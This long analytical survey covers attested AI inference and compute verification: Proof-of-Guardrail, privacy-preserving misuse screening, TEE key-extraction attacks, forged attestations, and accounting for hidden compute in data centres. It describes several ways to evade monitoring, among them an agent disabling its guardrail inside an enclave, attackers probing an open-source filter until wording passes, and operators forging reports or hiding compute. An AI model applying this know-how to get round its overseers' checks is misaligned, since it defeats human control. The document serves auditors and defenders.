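An audit log can leave out the conversation and record only the time, the model's hash, the computation used and whether the filter blocked the request. On a server with little traffic, even these details may identify one person, so hourly totals are safer. The operator controls the machine's network connection and could intercept the log messages. To prevent this, the program can number its reports and stop answering requests until it receives confirmation that the last report was logged. An operator who cuts the power just before a report is due would still destroy the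 entries since the previous one, so frequent reports limit the loss.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), from the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, built a working filter with this kind of evidence. They considered a developer who offers an AI agent as a chatbot and claims that a guardrail checks it. The user can't see whether the guardrail exists, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's instructions.

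1. The developer places an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, which controls everything that enters or leaves the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper when it starts.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so the developer can keep it secret and change it without changing the hash.
3. When a user sends a message, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail. The TEE then signs the measurement together with a hash of the message and the answer.
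4. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one expected for the published wrapper, and checks that the hash matches the conversation.

Attestable Audits requires a new audit for each new model. With this design, the developer can update the agent as often as necessary because the evidence is about the guardrail rather than the agent.

The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on its owner's behalf, and ran it in an AWS Nitro Enclave. Their two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

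| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's answer, same test set | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's answer, same test set | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing an attestation took about another 100 milliseconds, and checking it took the user about 5 milliseconds. Response times varied widely between messages, so the percentages are approximate.

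The enclave cost 18.5 times as much per hour ($0.192 compared with $0.0104), mainly because it needs a larger machine to keep the whole system in memory. For a single bot running all month, that is roughly $140 instead of $7.50, a difference that might bother a hobbyist but probably not a bank.

Jin and colleagues also simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect these changes, so the result mainly confirms that the team implemented them correctly. It provides little evidence about whether an attacker could get around the guardrail without changing the files.

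If the agent could run commands inside the enclave, it might switch off the guardrail, and the measurement would not include the agent's code. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only text instructions from the developer, not executable code.

A second weakness is that both the agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard ran on outside services during the test. The attestation covers the code that sent text to those services and acted on the replies, but not the models that produced them, so the user still has to trust the service to run the real Llama Guard. A provider could fix this by also running the guardrail model in a TEE and measuring its weights.

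### How much a running filter misses

The same experiments measured how well the guardrails worked. On ToxicChat, a set of chat messages, Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the unsafe items (a recall of 0.54), and 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe (a precision of 0.59). In the same mix of messages with 1,000 unsafe items, it would miss about 460 of them and flag about 915 items in total, about 375 of which would be safe.

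When unsafe content is rare, most of a filter's flags can be false alarms. Llama Guard passed 89% of the safe items and so wrongly flagged about 11%. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, the same filter would correctly flag about 540 out of a million requests and wrongly flag about 110,000. A provider could hardly suspend accounts based on these flags without having someone check them. Loki caught 81% of the non-factual items in its test, but recognised only 61% of the factual ones as factual. These results cover only two openly available tools, each on one test set. A large company's own filters may do much better, but attestation would not show whether they do.

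Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as proof of safety. The guardrail can make ordinary mistakes, and because it is open source, a malicious developer can download it and experiment until some wording gets through. A financial news bot could then give misleading advice with a valid proof attached. They recommend that users insist on guardrails that the research community regards as best practice, because few people can judge a guardrail by reading its code.

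### Does private inference blind providers to misuse?

Providers normally rely on people as well as software to find misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a combination of human review and real-time classifiers, which are versions of Claude that each look for a particular type of violation. If a service hides conversations from its staff, they can no longer review them. One could conclude that privacy and misuse prevention are incompatible, and that governments should ban private AI products.

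Gloria Z rejects that conclusion. A classifier inside the protected area can read a prompt just as the model can, and block it without revealing its contents to anyone outside. Flagged conversations could go to a second private system that makes moderation decisions under its own attested rules. Tetali likewise argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can support strong guardrails without routine human access. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems. WhatsApp's Private Processing already uses models to classify inputs.

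This works well for misuse that is visible in a single request, but some becomes visible only across several. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Each request could come from an ordinary researcher, but together they may suggest an attack. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect this pattern.

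Anthropic gave this as its reason for ending zero data retention on its most capable models. In June 2026 it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days if they used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and conceded in a risk report that the change would be unpopular. OpenAI replied in August with a preview of Private Safety Processing, which it said would find patterns across requests without giving its staff access to them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies. Both companies agreed that checking requests one at a time isn't enough, but disagreed about whether the provider has to hold the records. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that on September 1 Anthropic announced a plan that lets customers hold them instead.

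Even with a longer memory, automated screening doesn't replace everything staff do. A classifier finds the kinds of misuse its developers anticipated, but people reading flagged conversations may notice a new kind. Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer also helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, and its solution is for the customer to supply that reviewer.

### Who sees a flagged case

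Under Private Safety Processing, automated systems examine content in storage the customer controls, and OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company uses this information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and share some of them to appeal.

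In its API documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. It can then apply either Private Retention or Safety Retention, but it may use Safety Retention only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that examine a rolling window of a customer's traffic for problems, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and signs that someone has stolen the customer's login details. The systems send flags directly to the customer. Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, and only fully automated review rules out routine review by Anthropic's staff.

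| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can read a flagged case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage | The customer; OpenAI sees only a category and severity |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's systems, encrypted | No OpenAI reviewer, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's systems, if a classifier flags it | OpenAI staff |
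| Anthropic, with all three options | Customer's cloud account | The customer |

Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the scheme does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

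Sending flags to the customer makes sense if the person misusing the model is a rogue employee or a thief using the company's account. Banks in particular wanted this control. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of a financial industry group worked with Anthropic on who would hold the data and keys, and when a person could view the data.

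It works less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. A company using Claude to plan a cyberattack would receive the warnings about itself, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what Anthropic would learn from them. OpenAI would learn the category and severity, but it could not tell a real attack from a false alarm unless the customer shared the conversation, which a guilty customer has good reason not to do. A customer that controls the storage may also be able to delete or alter incriminating records. The provider could detect this by keeping a hash of each record instead of the record itself.

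Customers can see that the records are in their own account, and they can check their cloud company's access logs to see when someone reads them. They can't confirm from this that a particular classifier ran on every request, and an outside auditor can confirm even less. Neither company's announcement mentions published measurements of the screening software or an attestation that outsiders could request. According to Faisal, OpenAI's Private Inference is supposed to run in attested environments. Putting the screening software in the same environments could provide the missing evidence. For now, customers and auditors must rely mainly on each company's word and contracts that its safety screening runs as described.

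### Rules that depend on context or judgement

Screening across conversations also conflicts with anonymity. Apple and WhatsApp take steps to prevent their servers from learning which user sent a request, but a filter that connects requests made on different days needs to link them to the same person or account. One compromise is to store each user's encrypted history under a random label and let only an attested program decrypt it. The host could still give the program an old copy that lacks the recent entries, so the program also needs a trusted counter or an outside record to check that the copy is current.

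Coordination between accounts, which OpenAI lists among the risks it wants to detect, is harder still. If each customer's records are in separate storage under separate keys, no program can compare them unless every customer allows it. Comparing only the alerts would show, for example, that three customers triggered the same category in one week, which may be a coincidence.

Other rules need judgement even when all the context is available. A rule against helping with cyberattacks, for example, has to allow for people who defend networks and ask many of the same questions. The provider can give the case to a model with written instructions, and the signed record can show which model received which instructions, but people may still disagree about whether the decision was right. Users therefore need a way to appeal, which Tetali lists among the unsolved problems of these systems. If each answer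 had a signed record, a user who chose to disclose a conversation could prove that it was the one the filter blocked, and the reviewer wouldn't need access to anyone else's.

### Filters that only chosen auditors may read

Jin and colleagues require the guardrail to be open source so that users can check it. But a published guardrail is easier to evade, particularly if it lists the dangerous techniques it looks for. A provider may therefore want to publish only the guardrail's hash and let selected auditors read the guardrail itself.

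Gloria Z compares the model and the user's input to numbers in a calculation, which can perhaps stay private without harming the audit. The comparison is reasonable for privacy claims, where secret weights matter less than secret code. If the surrounding code gives the model no way to send data out, different weights won't create one. The comparison fails for a safety filter, because the weights determine what the filter blocks. Two classifiers could run identical code while one blocks instructions for making nerve gas and the other blocks nothing.

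Auditors could still test a secret filter by running dangerous and harmless prompts through it in a TEE and publishing the score with the filter's hash, as Attestable Audits does for models. The public would then know that the filter in use was the one the auditors tested, but would have to trust their choice of prompts. Similarly, *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative to Google's Private AI Compute, calls that system's assurances difficult to verify because outsiders can't inspect its source code or compiled programs.

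Some providers have begun to give chosen outsiders this kind of access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement includes a secure on-site environment and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Attestation would complement such a review. Assessors could record the hash of the filter they examined, and anyone could later check whether that filter was still in use.

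### The same machinery for surveillance or censorship

A TEE will enforce any rule written into the measured program. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, this lets the company limit the purposes for which its servers process messages. A government could also require the program to include a classifier that detects criticism of its leaders. The attestation would still be valid, and the classifier would run on every request without any employee reading the conversations.

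Limiting what leaves the protected area gives only partial protection. An alert that contains one of eight categories and one of four severity levels carries at most five bits of information, which is far too little to reveal the text of a prompt. But the police need only one bit to learn that a particular person asked about a banned subject. Similarly, an access rule that requires a signature from an authorisation module could be used to exclude journalists as easily as children.

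Gloria Z considers the erosion of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible outcomes, and suggests that auditors could also use attestation to check that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance. To do that, they would need to read the filter's rules. Reviewers can find a new category of forbidden speech in the next release if the filter is public, but if it is secret, the transparency log shows only that the hash changed, which also happens after every routine update. This is a strong argument for publishing at least the categories a filter looks for, who receives its alerts and what the alerts contain, even if the detailed patterns stay secret.

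Publication doesn't help much if the government runs the service and chooses the auditors. Ansari rated none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that operates the AI system. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

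## How far can the hardware and its makers be trusted?

An auditor who accepts a signed record of which model and filter ran assumes that only a genuine chip, running the attested software, could have produced the signature. Chip makers designed confidential computing for cloud customers who distrust the cloud company's administrators, and the assumption is fairly safe against them. But an auditor may face a provider that owns the machines, or a state with influence over a chip maker.

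### From a dishonest administrator to a hostile state

The makers' threat model assumes an administrator who controls all software outside the protected area but does not open the server. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that AMD and Intel exclude sophisticated physical attacks. They also exclude side channels, which are indirect leaks through, for example, timing or memory access patterns. Developers can prevent most side channels in their own programs, but users have to trust the site hosting the server to prevent physical attacks.

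That trade-off is reasonable with a large cloud company, which has cameras and locked cages and would gain little from breaking into its customers' machines. It is less reasonable when the provider owns the servers, as Meta does for WhatsApp's Private Processing, because the company being audited then also controls the building. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, found a similar problem in cryptocurrency networks, some of which admit any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is.

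A state could do more. Gloria Z describes a government that wants to train models secretly, may have had physical access to the data centre before any inspector arrived, and has leverage over the chip makers. Companies have little commercial reason to defend against such an adversary, so an auditor can't count on private AI products to protect against one.

| Adversary | Do prompts stay private? | Can an auditor rely on declarations? |
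|---|---|---|
| Administrator or cloud operator without physical access | Yes, on patched machines, apart from side channels | Yes, on patched machines |
| Provider that owns the machines and is willing to open them | Not from the provider | No, once the provider has extracted a key |
| State with influence over a chip maker | Not from the state, if the maker certifies false keys for it | No, if the maker certifies false keys for it |

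The favourable answers also assume that the reviewed software has no serious flaw.

### False reports that pass every check

An attacker who breaks into one server's protected memory can read the prompts on that server. Stealing the server's attestation key lets the attacker do much more, because the key can sign a report about software that never ran. The forged report's certificates still lead to the maker's root. Its nonce is correct because the attacker signs it on the spot, and its software hash matches the public log because the attacker copied it from there.

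The forger can then fabricate declarations and sign them with a key that the false report certifies. The declarations might name an approved model and record that a safety filter checked every request, while the real server runs a different model with no filter. The forgery therefore breaks the guarantees of accuracy and policy adherence as well as privacy. Careful code review doesn't help, because the server isn't running the reviewed code.

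Chuang and colleagues used keys taken from Intel machines to run AI workloads without any protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in another computer.

A stolen key belongs to a particular chip, whose identifier appears in the report or in the maker's certificate. If a provider used one stolen key for 1,000 servers, an auditor who kept a list of identifiers would see the same one 1,000 times. A wrongly certified key is worse, because anyone who can have keys certified at will can invent a new identifier for each imaginary server and needs no chip. Faking a server might not even require a false certificate. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it, so a state that obtained those secrets could sign reports in the name of real chips.

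Zero-knowledge proofs of which model ran would remain valid even then, but they would not restore privacy.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026, and the makers' replies

Several of the attacks needed only control of the host's software, which the makers do promise to defend against. In 2025 AMD disclosed a flaw that let an administrator load malicious microcode, the processor's lowest-level instructions, and so break the secrecy and integrity of a confidential virtual machine. AMD released updates. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* summarises an October 2025 AMD bulletin about another flaw, which let an administrator undermine the integrity of a virtual machine's memory. AMD again provided firmware updates.

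Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, cite two more 2026 attacks on AMD's technology. Fabricked bypassed the hardware's protection of virtual machines, and StackWarp could corrupt data or redirect a program inside one. Shen and Qin say AMD has issued firmware and microcode updates against such attacks.

TDXRay traced which parts of memory Intel's confidential virtual machines were using. In a document also called *TDXRay*, AMD reviews the same techniques for its own products and classes them as known and out of scope. Shen also reported MilanLaunchy, which ran unauthorised code on the security processor of an older AMD generation. AMD says in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) that firmware from 2021 onwards prevents it.

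Other attacks required physical access. WireTap and Battering RAM could expose attestation keys on older Intel servers. Intel (2025) called such attacks out of scope and declined to list them in the public register of vulnerabilities. TEE.fail then used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from newer, fully updated Intel machines and signing keys from a program inside an AMD virtual machine. Intel did not change its position (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025), and The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD planned no mitigations. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* describes advisories from both companies but mentions no reply from NVIDIA, although the attack also defeated its GPU attestation.

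AMD responded differently to a later report of a physical attack that could run code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) places the attack outside the threat model but provides fixes.

GPUThor corrupted GPU memory despite error correction. NVIDIA responded in August by updating its security guidance, according to OSG (2026), a research computing consortium. That guidance covers GPUs in general rather than confidential computing.

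Chipmakers can usually fix software flaws with an update, but they can't fix TEE.fail that way on current chips. When they moved from protecting small programs on PCs to protecting whole virtual machines on servers, they accepted weaker encryption so that they could encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption engine with a microcode update. Software countermeasures exist, but The Hacker News says they are likely to be expensive.

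The Hacker News also found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is more reassuring for a cloud customer than for an auditor, because a provider that wanted to forge its own declarations would attack its own machines on its own premises, where probably nobody would report it.

### Patch levels, and a seed that defeats them

AMD designed its attestation keys so that a break in old firmware would not affect newer firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly to obtain a separate value for each version number from 255 down to 0:

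s₂₅₅ = root seed, sᵢ₋₁ = Hash(sᵢ)

The chip derives the signing key for firmware version n from a secret value, sₙ. An attacker who breaks version 5 can hash s₅ repeatedly to get the values for version 4 and below. The hash can't be reversed, so s₆ stays secret. Once the operator installs version 6, the chip signs with a key that the attacker doesn't have. In practice, the chip repeats this process for three layers of software, each with its own version number. AMD's earlier technology used the same signing key for every firmware version, so a stolen key still worked after a firmware update.

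The design depends on keeping the root seed secret. On the EPYC 7003 series, the first generation with SEV-SNP, Shen and Qin extracted the seed using only software, which let them forge valid reports for any firmware version, however new. AMD replied that the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits an already disclosed flaw, and that it saw no need for action.

AMD is right that current firmware blocks the first step. But the operator chooses which firmware to install, so it could reinstall an old version, extract the seed and then sign reports that name the newest version. Checking for a minimum patch level, as WhatsApp's app does, would not detect this. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on only one generation of chips. An auditor with no independent reason to trust the operator would probably have to reject that generation altogether.

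Version numbers also don't always show whether a machine has a fix. In its August 2026 bulletin, AMD notes that the update for the EPYC 7003 series did not change the bootloader's version number, and it lists a separate platform status bit. A verifier that compared only version numbers could fail to distinguish a patched machine from an unpatched one. AMD had released the first of these fixes in November 2025, so for nine months an auditor who relied on public bulletins would not have known to ask for it.

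### Revoked keys and old reports

When a maker learns that someone has stolen a key, it can add the key's certificate to a revocation list. The TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that produced false attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel revoked the key in November 2025 and asked everyone who verifies Intel attestations to download the new list. A sample verification program that came with the bot kept accepting the false attestations because it contained an old copy of the list.

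The maker can revoke a stolen key only if someone notices the theft and reports it. Researchers who extract keys publish their results, but a provider that had extracted one to deceive its auditor would keep quiet.

Reports also lose value with age. Suppose a report from March lists firmware version 8, and in June researchers disclose a serious flaw in that version. Gloria Z argues that an auditor should treat machines on the old version as insecure from the moment the maker patches the flaw. The March report also becomes less convincing, since the provider may have known about the flaw before anyone published it. If the provider installs version 9 in July, the auditor still learns nothing about what the machine did in March.

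A stolen key also allows backdating. Someone who steals a key in June can sign a declaration that claims to be from March. A transparency log protects against this because it shows that a declaration existed by a certain date. Declarations logged before the theft are still useful as evidence if the auditor can establish when the theft happened.

### Ansari's ratings

Ansari's taxonomy of September 2026 covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, 15 of which already have a commercial technical basis in production at a major provider. Ansari rates TEE-based attestation of inference "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or expansion. Cloud companies were already selling confidential machines, but none of the four AI providers in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered attested inference through its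 API.

Ansari also rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as user or deployer (the party that runs the service). Attestation was adequate against two of the 12, partly effective against six, inadequate against one and not applicable to three. Against a highly capable state deployer, 17 of the 20 mechanisms were inadequate. The three that were at least partly effective were attestation, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and limits on how fast customers can send requests. A state can avoid most of the other mechanisms by running models on its own machines. Attestation is still an obstacle, but the state might compromise the hardware maker's keys.

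These ratings are Ansari's own judgement. A second person independently re-rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven mechanisms, neither figure is precise. The second person did not re-rate the mechanisms against adversaries, so the conclusion about states depends on Ansari's reasoning alone. That reasoning is persuasive because most of the mechanisms assume that whoever runs the platform cooperates.

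The evidence on products dates from May 2026, before Cohere's encrypted tier and OpenAI's Private Inference pilot, and the four providers it covers do not include Apple or Meta. "Near-term" therefore now looks cautious for private inference, though it may still be fair for attestation that a regulator could use. New products don't change the result for states, because they rely on the same chip makers' keys.

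### Guarding and inspecting the machines

Until new chips fix the physical weaknesses, the most practical defence is to keep attackers away from the machines and give remote verifiers evidence that the machines are protected in this way. Several schemes let the organisation that holds a machine vouch for it. In Sakurai's version, the organisation reads the unique identifier of each chip in its data centre and signs a certificate containing it. After the usual checks, a verifier compares the identifier in the attestation with the one in the certificate. If an attacker has extracted a key from a machine at home, the forged attestation carries that machine's identifier, which has no certificate.

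The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. The organisation can also revoke a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the chip maker.

AMD and Intel have their own versions. AMD can issue special attestation keys to registered cloud companies. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements should be open to any owner, but cover only Intel's chips. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines two roots of trust, one from the chip maker and one from the data centre operator. Flashbots develops software for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Such networks urgently need these schemes because strangers run many of their machines.

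All this helps if an independent cloud company holds the machines, but not if the provider under audit signs certificates for its own chips. Sakurai excludes that case from its threat model and leaves each organisation responsible for its own physical security.

An auditor could take over the role of the endorsing organisation by inspecting the servers, sealing them, recording the chips' identifiers and signing the certificates. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a shared register of machines, already does something similar. According to Sakurai, its methods include having members witness machines in person and attaching tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each new entry. Such checks are expensive, and a data centre with 10,000 GPUs has many servers to seal and revisit.

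Inspectors may also arrive too late, since seals cannot protect a key that the operator extracted before the first visit. Where the hardware allows it, a reset at installation can replace the information that an attacker might have copied. Inspectors would have to be present for the reset and secure the machine immediately afterwards.

### Requiring reports from several makers

An auditor can reduce its dependence on one maker by requiring evidence from two. For example, a provider could run the same job on an AMD machine and an Intel machine, and the auditor could accept a declaration only if both machines sign matching results. A forger would then need keys from both makers. However, both machines hold the prompt and the weights in readable form, so an attacker needs to break only one to steal them. Schnabl and colleagues note this trade-off between integrity and confidentiality in their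 work on attested audits.

Suppose, for illustration, that each maker's technology has an independent 5% chance of being broken. With one maker, integrity and confidentiality each have a 5% chance of failing. With two, integrity fails only if both technologies are broken, a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. Confidentiality fails if either is broken, a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Using two makers therefore suits tests on public questions or published models better than private conversations.

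Apple's plan for its servers in Google's data centres need not have this drawback, though it requires two roots of trust for components that could leak user data. One machine can be verified with keys from two makers, without sending a copy of the prompt to a second machine. The data's security would still depend on the processor that handles it.

The calculation also assumes that the makers fail independently. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all headquartered in the United States, so one government could pressure all three. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable for the parties to an international treaty to rely only on makers from one country. Adding a maker from another country would make collusion between makers less likely, but each government might worry about prompts and weights on the other country's chips.

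### Who certifies the keys

Shared certification would keep the data on one machine but divide the power to certify that machine's key as genuine. For example, a treaty could require certificates from the chip maker and authorities in two rival countries, so that no single government could certify a key for a chip that does not exist. Ansari suggests that international agreements could create shared certification authorities, which no country can build alone. A public register of certified chips would also let inspectors check certifications against production and shipping records.

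Shared certification doesn't protect a real key from theft. If the maker generated the key and kept a copy, it could sign false reports even though all the certificates were correct.

Tiny, uncontrollable manufacturing differences make each chip's circuits behave slightly differently. With a physically unclonable function, the chip derives a secret key from these differences when it needs one, so the maker has no reason to generate a key or keep a list of secrets. Gloria Z presents this as the only way to avoid trusting whoever supplied the key.

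Even then, some trust would still be needed. Someone has to confirm that a public key came from a genuine chip and not from a program imitating one, ideally while several parties watch at the factory. The parties also need confidence that the circuit has no hidden way to reveal the private key. And the chip has to use that key to sign reports, so an attacker might steal the key at that point.

### Open designs

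Outsiders can't inspect most of the hardware and firmware that attestation depends on. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for chips' security components so that anyone can check them for mistakes or back doors. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open hardware until companies began to support such projects, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks.

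Experience with firmware suggests that openness helps researchers find flaws. AMD published part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, and according to Shen and Qin, a researcher then found several flaws in it, some caused by typing errors. Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer the undocumented parts of the chip to discover that its root seed was poorly protected.

Publishing a chip's design doesn't show that the factory followed it. An auditor can rebuild software and compare hashes, but customers have no equivalent test for a finished chip. Inspectors could visit the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust them. Even if a security component's design is open, the rest of the processor or GPU may still be secret.

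Publication would not have removed the weakness behind the recent physical attacks either. Intel described the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021, four years before researchers used them to extract Intel's keys.

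## What would it take to account for every AI chip in a data centre?

An attestation covers only one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the server's hypervisor could start a second virtual machine that bypasses all monitoring, and that the reviewed software in the first couldn't detect it because the two are isolated from each other. An auditor could check thousands of genuine attestations, find only approved work, and miss a training run elsewhere in the data centre.

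*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats accounting for every chip in a data centre as a separate task from checking declared work and from finding secret data centres. The auditor knows where the data centre is and has to confirm that the declarations account for all the chips inside.

### How much a hidden 1% can do

In Gloria Z's example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each one performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is close to the rated speed of an H100, which Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the operator leaves 1% of this capacity out of the declarations, the hidden work runs at

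0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

and reaches 10²⁴ operations after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

10²⁴ is the "strict threshold" in a treaty that MIRI has drafted to restrict AI training. It refers to the total number of operations in a training run, so an operator can't stay under it by training slowly. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act, by comparison, presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. The hidden 1% would need more than three years to reach the EU figure and almost 32 years to reach the American one. How complete the declarations have to be therefore depends heavily on the limit the auditor enforces.

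The calculation also assumes that the hidden chips always run at their rated speed. Training usually runs slower than this, because GPUs have to wait for data and for one another. At 40% of the rated speed, the hidden work would take 289 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, and at 20% it would take 579 days. When the declared work underuses its chips, the effect is the opposite, because more capacity is left for hidden work.

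An operator with 10,000 GPUs could hide 1% of its computing capacity by leaving 100 GPUs out of its reports, or by running unreported work on every GPU for 1% of the time. The second method is awkward for training, which needs many chips to work together, but every chip still appears on the auditor's list. The auditor needs checks that can detect both methods.

### Getting a report from every chip

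Gloria Z suggests that it might be possible to account for every chip in a building if each one had to attest that it was running the approved code. In practice, this would require six things.

1. **An inventory.** The auditor lists the identity of every accelerator, using delivery records and a count on site. NVIDIA's recent GPUs already have unique identity keys. The auditor still needs a list that doesn't come only from the operator.
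2. **A report from each accelerator.** The chip signs a statement of its identity, its firmware version and whether its confidential mode is on. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can do this. Its older generations can't, so an auditor would have to monitor them from outside or ask the operator to replace them.
3. **A link between the accelerator and the machine using it.** Today only the processor's report ties the two together, which is why a stolen Intel key was enough to pass off a GPU in another computer as part of the machine. New firmware that made the GPU sign the identity of its partner would give the auditor evidence from both sides.
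4. **Repeated challenges.** A report from the morning doesn't show what the chip did in the afternoon. The auditor has to send fresh nonces at random times, which current chips can answer, although somebody would have to build the system that challenges 10,000 of them.
5. **A rule for silent chips.** GPUs break down, and technicians take them away for repair. The auditor should assume that a silent chip is doing hidden work unless it is switched off under seal. If 100 of the 10,000 GPUs are out of service on an ordinary day, they alone could account for the hidden 1%. This rule needs seals and storage rooms rather than new chips.
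6. **A lock.** The chip must refuse to run anything unattested. Current GPUs don't, since benchmark teams run the same servers with and without protection. A lock needs new firmware at least, and probably new hardware if it is to withstand the owner of the machine.

To quantify the fourth requirement, suppose the auditor challenges each chip once an hour on average, at unpredictable times, and the operator can't restore the declared software quickly enough to answer. Another chip can't answer for the challenged one, because each chip signs with its own key. A hidden six-hour job would have a probability of e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, of escaping every challenge. A ten-minute job would escape about 85% of the time, but an operator who tried it 30 times would have less than a 1% chance of never being caught.

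The lock is the hardest part. Baker and colleagues outline a version based on permanent secure boot, in which a chip starts only approved system software. That software would write a signed certificate for every workload, and the operator could neither delete a certificate nor prevent the chip from making one. A stricter version would slow the chip down unless it regularly received a signed licence, so an undeclared data centre full of such chips would soon become useless.

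The idea that chips should keep evidence for inspectors goes back at least to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit proposed that a chip's firmware should occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors could later retrieve snapshots from a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's training records.

Later proposals would also measure or limit the amount of computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy that predates the one on inference, compares three designs. The first spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which disables part of it when a licensed allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but every block would be physically exposed on the chip's surface.

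The second design, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a separate processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof case. It would monitor all instructions and data passing through. One processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The third design reuses the counters NVIDIA builds into its GPUs, which makes it the cheapest and, in Ansari's judgement, the weakest against a dishonest operator.

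Ansari places on-chip metering in the category "requires R&D" because there are no working prototypes. The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

### Adding up the declared work

Without a lock, an auditor can still compare the declared work with what the hardware could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this method, known as compute accounting. A developer that wants to prove it did not train a model above some limit provides receipts for all the workloads in its data centres. The receipts show that none of the work contributed to such a model, and together they account for the data centres' full capacity.

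In practice the totals won't match so neatly. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of recomputation during training, in which a chip repeats some calculations to avoid storing their results. An operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, a gap much larger than hiding 1% of the work would create. An auditor who expected the lower number would wrongly suspect hidden work, but accepting the higher number without checking would let a dishonest operator use a third of the computation for something else.

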